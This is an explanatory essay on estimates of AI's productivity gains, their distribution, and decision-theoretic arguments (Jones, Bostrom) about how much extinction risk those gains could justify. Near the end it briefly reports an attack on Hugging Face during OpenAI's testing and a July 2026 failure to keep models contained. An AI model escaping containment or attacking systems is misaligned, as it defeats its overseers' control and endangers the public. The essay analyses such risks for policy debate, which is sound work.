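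Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) used the company's own model, Claude, to read 100,000 of its conversations with users and guess how long a professional would have taken without help. The guesses implied a time saving of about 80 percent per task. If every American company adopted such tools within ten years, labour productivity would grow an extra 1.8 percent a year and TFP an extra 1.1 percent. When tested on 1,000 real programming jobs with recorded times, Claude's guesses were only slightly less accurate than the programmers' own. But the guesses left out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends.

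In January 2026 Anthropic cut its estimate of AI's productivity gains to account for how often Claude fails. The new estimate was between 1.0 and 1.2 percent a year, or between 0.6 and 0.8 percent if the tasks AI can't speed up hold back the rest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When software sent tasks to Claude directly, it succeeded on about 60 percent of those that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five. A company that wanted only to advertise would have had little reason to publish the lower figures.

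| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 |
| Arnon | Productivity and GDP | About 0.15 |
| OECD | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | TFP | 0.07–1.24 |
| Aghion and Bunel, earlier revolutions | Productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Labour productivity | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Labour productivity | 0.6–1.2 |
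| Baily and colleagues | Productivity and output | 0.8–1.7 |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts what AI saves on today's tasks but not new drugs, new products or faster science, which the optimists care about most. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismisses these in a single sentence, although greater use of computing power in research could by itself double productivity growth.

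Baily and colleagues also think faster innovation will matter more in the long run. In their example, productivity grows 2 percent a year, and AI makes the people whose work produces that growth 20 percent more productive, so growth rises to 2.4 percent. The economy is about 4 percent larger than it would have been after ten years, and 17 percent larger after forty.

One of the three, Anton Korinek, has since worked on a more detailed model of the economy in which this effect arrives slowly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even if AI advances extremely fast. Scientists still have to run physical experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. They call this a probable lower bound because their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.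 Anthropic's research institute published the paper, but the model could produce small gains as easily as large ones.

They set out three scenarios for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them.

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | Rise in productivity on those tasks | Rise in TFP | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
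| Extreme | 30% | About 120% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

The short formula nearly reproduces the fourth column. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of tasks and raises productivity on them by 57 percent, or 0.45 as a natural logarithm. Labour is 60 percent of costs. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45 by 0.6 gives 3.2 percent, close to the full model's 3.1. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies respond by building more data centers and other capital.

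All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026, when AI did 1 to 2 percent of the economy's tasks. They differ little before 2028, so we can't tell from current statistics which one we are in.

### Evidence from single tasks

Trials are the best way to measure AI's effect on one person doing one task, because researchers can randomly choose who gets to use it. The economist Alex Imas reviews the evidence up to March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and finds it mixed but leaning heavily towards gains.

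| Setting | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support at a software company | 5,172 staff | 14–15% more problems solved per hour; 30–35% more for the least experienced |
| Programming at three large companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more completed code changes |
| Management consulting | 758 consultants | 25% faster on tasks that suited AI; 19 percentage points worse on tasks that didn't |
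| Small businesses in Kenya | 640 owners | No average change in revenue or profit |
| Programming on open-source projects | 16 developers | 19% slower |

In the customer support study, the company introduced its assistant to different teams at different times, without randomizing the order, and the researchers compared teams that had it with teams still waiting. In Kenya, business owners who were already doing well earned about 15 percent more with AI advice, while those who were struggling earned 8 to 10 percent less, perhaps because it takes judgement to know which advice to ignore.

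METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the last trial in early 2025. The developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. It made them 19 percent slower, but afterward they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The slowdown hasn't lasted. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported that developers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, while new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither result ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thought the real gain was larger, because by then many developers didn't submit tasks they refused to do without AI.

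The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because several estimates of the national gain rely on asking people how much time AI saves them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used such answers to estimate that AI had raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared. If other workers misjudge their time as badly as METR's developers did, that figure could be far too high. Workers may also take the saved time as leisure, which is good for them but doesn't add to GDP.

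### Evidence from companies

AI may speed up only some of the work behind a company's finished products. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. That is impressive, but developers told to double a count can also do so by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

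A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. The first two figures are compatible if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding is a share *s* of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / 2.8), which equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36 percent. According to Claude's estimates for Anthropic, programmers spend 38 percent of their time writing, maintaining, analysing and rewriting code. The rest goes on meetings, testing and other work that a release still requires.

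Surveys of executives suggest smaller effects in the wider economy. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and other economists surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

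Baslandze and colleagues put similar questions to 748 senior finance executives, mostly in the United States, around the end of 2025. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent. The economists also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, and used the answers to calculate the gain in revenue per worker. It was about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The economists think the rest of the reported gain will appear in revenue later. Another possible explanation, given METR's result, is that executives also overestimate how much AI helps.

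Even 0.4 percent in one year is large compared with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years. But firms' gains don't simply add up to a national gain. The executives who saw the largest gains had mostly invested in AI to create better products or reach customers more effectively. If a bank uses AI to win customers from another bank, its revenue per worker rises and its rival's falls, but the country produces about as much as before.

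Two European studies in Imas's review had different results. Economists who matched more than 12,000 European firms with similar American ones estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, and by more at firms that also trained their staff. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The records don't include output, so the workers may have produced more without earning more.

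### The national statistics

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If that difference of 0.7 points lasted a decade, it would leave the average American about 7 percent richer. Economists disagree about how much of the faster growth comes from AI.

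Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's productivity take-off was finally visible. Government statisticians had just cut their count of American jobs by about 403,000, while GDP had kept growing strongly. If fewer people produce the same output, productivity is higher. Brynjolfsson calculated that it had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and had doubted that AI was affecting the figures, agreed in March that it might be. He noted that productivity was 2.2 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from just before the pandemic.

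Carollo and colleagues disagree. They think AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that growth rose mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago also notes that growth settled at its faster rate in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and while companies were spending little on AI. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often as the pandemic ended, which tends to move workers to where they produce more.

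Syverson also checked whether productivity sped up most in the industries that use AI most, such as finance and information. The link was positive but too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens it, because shops became much more productive without using much AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the strength of the link, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky.

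The newest figures slightly support the sceptics' view. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, well below Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 percent for 2025, although companies used far more AI than they had the year before. Within the quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. That rate will probably be revised upward, because the Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of the quarter's GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, as Hot Air's *Gulp* (2026) reports. The revision might lift productivity growth over the year to about 2.4 percent.

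Revisions this large are a reason for caution about both readings. The statisticians also raised their second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, a change as large as the whole acceleration economists are trying to explain. If AI is adding a few tenths of a percent a year, as the surveys of executives suggest, nobody could yet detect it reliably in the national totals.

Brynjolfsson has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon, who doubts that new technology will raise growth much. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a geekway article by a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson, reports that Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Given the average so far, he will lose only if growth drops below about 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade. He could easily win for reasons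 other than AI.

### Why the gains might be hidden

Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock have proposed a reason, which they call the productivity J-curve, why official figures might miss the early gains from a new technology. Suppose an insurer pays 50 employees for a year to reorganise how it handles claims around AI. Statisticians would have counted an office built by those employees as output, but they don't count a better way of working, so the insurer appears to have used 50 people to produce nothing and its measured productivity falls. A few years later it handles more claims with the same staff, and statisticians overstate its productivity growth because they never counted the investment.

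Electricity and computers both took decades to raise productivity much, so the idea is plausible. Syverson says the period of understatement can last well over ten years. That makes the theory hard to refute, because someone who believes in AI's gains can attribute slow growth to the early dip and fast growth to the later rise. To test it fairly, its supporters would have to say in advance when they expect the dip to end, but Syverson thinks it is too early to know where on the curve the economy is.

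Some gains may never appear in the figures. Baily and colleagues note that statisticians sometimes value the work of people such as researchers by the hours they put in, so their measured productivity can't rise even if they achieve more. GDP would also record the gains from the Swedish mammography trial badly. It would count the radiologists' time that the hospital saves, but a woman whose cancer is found earlier gains something worth much more than the price of the scan.

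### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP through investment, such as building data centers, and through use, such as an insurer handling more claims with the same staff. People often confuse the two. Construction counts as output in the year it takes place, even if the data center is never put to worthwhile use. The dominant-upside view is about the gains from use. A boom in data centers shows that investors expect those gains to be large, but investors can be wrong, as they were when they paid for far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s.

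Spending on data centers also adds less to GDP than the headline sums, because statisticians subtract imports. If a $10 billion center contains $6 billion of imported chips, GDP rises by only $4 billion. The spending raises costs for other people too. Carollo and colleagues find that data centers' demand for memory chips and similar goods has pushed up prices enough to raise overall inflation.

Syverson says that the faster growth since 2022 appears in total factor productivity as well as in labour productivity, so extra equipment doesn't explain all of it. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed ordinary firms, not the few that build AI, and found that new equipment accounted for only a small part of their productivity gains. Many bought subscriptions instead, and the median firm in the survey expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

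### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public what economic effects they expected from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their answers.

The economists expected AI to improve a great deal but the economy to change little. They put a 47 percent chance on moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can finish programming jobs that take a person five days and run laboratories with some supervision. They put a 14 percent chance on rapid progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The typical economist expected GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year over the long run to 2050, given their own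 beliefs about how fast AI would improve. If progress was rapid, the typical forecast was 3.5 percent a year, which would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would.

Growth of 3.5 percent is surprisingly low if machines can do almost everything. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does less than that, yet GDP grows 15.4 percent a year by 2030. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast new abilities turn into output. The economists in the survey argued that power stations and data centers take years to build, that companies change slowly, and that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gains. They were also very unsure, and in the rapid case their typical range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent.

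Todd's comparison found that forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, so a 14 percent chance of rapid progress may prove too low. But those who expected the economy to stay close to its old path despite better AI have been about right so far.

### Who receives the gains

Andreessen argues that employers pay more productive workers more. Workers' share of output is a rough check on that, because the share stays the same if pay keeps up with productivity. It has been falling, and in the third quarter of 2026 pay and benefits came to 53.0 percent of output in American businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that workers across the whole economy received 49.6 percent of national income, the first time since 1929 that their share has been below half. Over the year to the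 third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent, while hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation.

AI isn't the main reason labour's share has declined, since the wider measure has fallen from about 58 percent in 1970 and fell faster in the 2000s. Economists usually blame weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing power of a few large companies. AI could make the trend worse. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who use a broader definition, labour's share starts at 60 percent and falls by 2030 to 59.4, 56.1 or 45.2 percent.

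In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45 percent of it instead of 60. Since 1.32 × 0.45 is about 0.60, their total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in all other jobs, such as building and nursing assistance, are 34 percent higher.

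The effect on wages depends on how easily companies can build more capital. If investors can quickly add enough data centers to meet demand, competition holds down the return on each, and wages rise. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is then 30 percent higher than without AI, but if capital grows very slowly, it is 9 percent lower. The economists assumed something in between. Their long-run prediction is more optimistic than their prediction for 2030 because capital has time to catch up, and almost all the gains then go to workers. This holds only while people are still better or cheaper than machines at some tasks.

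The trials suggested that AI could narrow the gaps between workers, because the least experienced usually gained most. In an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, access to an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap in performance between people with more and less education. But outside the trials, people choose whether to use AI, and those who do are mostly well-paid office workers. Companies may also respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, even though it makes them more useful. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records up to September 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent relative to other workers. Other researchers found that unemployment in those occupations started rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

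The economists in Karger's survey expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75 percent of the country's wealth by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, and 80 percent by 2050, a share it last held in 1939. In that case, they also expected the proportion of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

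A government could share the gains. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, moving about 9 percent of GDP a year to cognitive workers would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare combined, but no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. When Chinese imports closed American factories in the 2000s, the country as a whole gained from cheaper goods, but most of the towns that lost factories never received anything close to compensation.

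## Whether a large gain outweighs a small chance of catastrophe

In decision theory, one choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible outcome and better in at least one. A shopper offered one loaf or two for the same price can choose without thinking about probabilities, but a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance has to consider how likely a fire is, because the insurance is better if the house burns down and worse if it doesn't.

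Building AI as fast as possible would be worse than building it slowly in any future where haste got everyone killed, so it does not dominate the slower option. People who hold the dominant-upside view therefore need to argue that building fast has the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They can't calculate that without a probability of catastrophe.

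Going slower may lower the chance of catastrophe by giving researchers time to make AI safe. Someone might overlook this and argue that AI will either kill everyone or not, and that we may as well have the gains sooner in either case. A student could argue in the same way that he will either pass or fail tomorrow's exam, so he may as well spend the evening in the pub, but studying would improve his chance of passing. The argument works only for someone who thinks speed makes no difference to the risk, perhaps because China would build the same system anyway.

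### The break-even risk

Suppose the value of being dead is zero, the value of life as it is now is B (the baseline), and AI would add G if all went well. People who turn AI down keep B. People who go ahead get B + G with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. The two choices are equally good when (1 − p) × (B + G) = B, so the break-even risk is:

p = G / (B + G)

The loss in a catastrophe is the life people already have, so B here is the L of the earlier formula.

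To use the formula, we have to compare being richer with being alive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which a journal published in 2024. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes annually.

We also need to know how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have a lot. The simplest assumption is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year with consumption c is 6 + ln(c), so B is 6. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth for ten years would make consumption 16 percent higher. The natural logarithm of 1.16 is 0.148, so the break-even risk is 0.148 / 6.148, or 2.4 percent.

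Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than a logarithmic scale implies. They measure how fast with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With γ = 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. It never reaches 7, so G stays below 1 and the break-even risk stays below 1/7, about 14 percent.

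| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66%, Acemoglu's estimate for ten years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Doubling | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Just under 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

For gains of the size most economists expect, even a 3 percent chance of extinction is too high, and the choice of γ hardly matters. The choice matters much more if the chance is 10 percent, the median researcher's estimate. To justify that risk, consumption would have to nearly double if γ is 1 and triple if γ is 2. If γ is 3, no increase in consumption would be enough.

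Large gains probably come with large dangers, though. An AI that raises consumption by 0.66 percent in a decade is probably too weak to kill everyone, but one that makes people ten times richer might be strong enough. So an optimist can't fairly combine the gains of a superintelligence with the risks of a much weaker AI, and a pessimist can't do the reverse.

The table also describes an average person, and the gains may not reach everybody. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, workers' total income hardly changes. A worker who owns no shares and gains nothing has a break-even risk of zero. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 29 percent for unlimited wealth, but someone who consumes five times the average would accept only 3 percent. The people who run AI companies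 are much richer than that, so getting richer can't justify much risk to their own lives.

### Running a dangerous machine for a while

Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year people use it. The gain justifies the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six times today.

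If the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent and utility is logarithmic, people should run the machine for 40 years. They would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but would face a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never switch the machine on with either value of γ. Jones says that both annual risks are made up, and the result depends heavily on the true risk, which nobody knows.

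Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, adds ordinary growth without AI. This weakens the case for taking high risks, because people who turn AI down still get richer. Jones includes such growth in his second model, where the danger comes all at once. In that model, if consumption would grow 2 percent a year without AI, the ceiling on acceptable risk for γ = 2 is 7 percent instead of 14.

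### What would justify zero

Jensen Huang's "0% chance" covers only the period to 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* quotes him at length, and he gave no figure for later years. Evan Hubinger's estimate was 10 percent over a decade. If that risk were spread evenly, about 4 percent would fall before the end of 2030, so the two men do disagree, but by less than the headlines suggested. In July, Huang had set no time limit when he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

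A probability of exactly zero for AI catastrophe is hard to defend, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Someone who believed it would have to keep believing it even if a thousand AI systems attacked people tomorrow.

Scientists can sometimes show that a risk is extremely close to zero. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other planets at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. There is no similar record for AI more capable than people, because people have never lived alongside it.

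Huang could argue more narrowly that an AI would need weapons, laboratories or control of essential systems to kill everyone by 2030, and that it might not be able to get them in four years without people noticing. That would be a good reason to think the risk by 2030 is low, but it would give little reason to think the same about 2040. If AI would make people 16 percent richer, and the only alternative were to do without it, he would also have to show only that the chance of extinction is below about 2 percent, not that it is zero.

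In the same interview, Huang said that companies should go as fast as they can but should never release unsafe products. Withholding unsafe products would protect people if the danger began at release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

### AI that cures disease

If AI also halves the death rate in Jones's model, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200 and the break-even risk of extinction rises sharply.

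| | AI raises growth to 10% a year | The same, and halves the death rate | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | The same, and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and adds the 1 percent chance of dying, so people in effect discount by 2 percent. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth a third more. That justifies a risk of about 25 percent, even if nobody gets any richer. Medical advances are therefore a better argument for accepting a large risk than productivity gains are.

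Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* taught many people to fear AI, has pushed this argument much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless something changes.

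He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine designed by a superintelligence could keep everyone's annual chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

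The 97 percent figure depends on treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and in later versions of the model he gives extra years less value the longer a life already is. The calculation would also give the same answer if superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain, even though the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

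Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, doubts that this caveat is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon must get from a patient, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

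Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the replies to Bostrom's forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also expected people to quote the paper as vague support for going faster. Within days, Anthropic's Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

Bostrom answered Kulveit that patients make the final decision but still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is fair, and someone with a terminal illness may reasonably want to take a risk that a healthy 25-year-old doesn't, but a launch would expose both of them to it.

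### Whether future generations count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He used to be known for the opposite approach. In 2003 he showed that if we also count everyone who might live in the future, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely, because extinction would prevent all those future lives while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

One commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom now does, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in thousands of years. The commenter then asked him to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a disaster. The example is a good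 answer to Bostrom because it shows that people want humanity to continue even if they don't value each possible descendant as much as their own children.

Counting future people makes Jones's results more extreme. If AI brings only wealth, the break-even risk falls towards zero as future people are given more weight. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. But this result assumes that people who reject AI now will never find another way to live longer. If they could have the same medicine 50 years later with less risk, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting.

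Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't use the argument from future generations, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people now to make extinction slightly less likely. They add that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

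### The cost of delay

The break-even formula compares having AI's gains with never having them. Few people in the 2026 dispute wanted to give them up for good. Amodei asked for a slower pace, under which people would get the same gains later.

For someone with 40 years to live, delaying AI by a year loses about a fortieth as much as giving up the gain forever, so a reduction in risk about a fortieth as large is enough to justify it. With logarithmic utility, if AI would raise consumption by 16 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If AI would raise consumption tenfold, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 0.7 points.

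We can do the same calculation for medicine. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would have ended death on the day of its launch, a year's delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 points. Suppose a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, that is a full point, so the delay is worthwhile. At a risk of 1 percent it is only 0.1 points, which is too little to justify waiting if AI really would end death at once.

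Bostrom also works out how long to wait. The table shows some of his results, before he discounts future years.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
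| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Waiting is least useful when safety work achieves almost nothing, and people don't have to wait long when safety work lowers the risk very quickly. In the 10 percent row, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent.

That figure is too high even by Bostrom's own standards. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual death rate of 0.75 percent. With the actual rate, the launch point falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the wait when the risk starts at 20 percent grows from eight months to more than 11 years.

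Counting future generations lowers the acceptable AI risk at launch further. People who care only about humanity's survival would wait until the danger from nuclear war or engineered diseases in the meantime outweighed the gain in safety. If those dangers add up to a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, they should launch when the AI risk is just under 1 percent, after about 29 years if it starts at 20 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

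Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He expects that researchers will probably learn most about a dangerous system once they can test it, so he often recommends building it quickly and then waiting months or a few years before releasing it. Amodei gave a similar reason for not pausing in 2023. Bostrom's plan requires a developer to keep the finished system contained while studying it, which OpenAI failed to do with much weaker models in July 2026.

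A pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, that a temporary ban might become permanent, and that computing power might build up in the meantime, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities for any of them. He is more favourable to a leading company using up its lead on safety work, although he notes that any such lead is only a few months.

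### Paying to lower the risk

People can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it infected.

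Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive now. If Jones also counts one future generation of the same size, the best spending level rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

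Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. He varied the risk from 0 to 2 percent and the effectiveness of spending from zero to almost complete. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, far more than anyone spends on AI safety.

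Growiec and Prettner (2025) get a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a model in which a planner looks after everyone's welfare. The planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a risk of extinction that looks almost negligible. The planner would give up more if AI made the economy grow faster, because people would then have more to lose. In this model, faster growth, which optimists usually treat as a reason to accept the danger, is also a reason to spend more on removing it.
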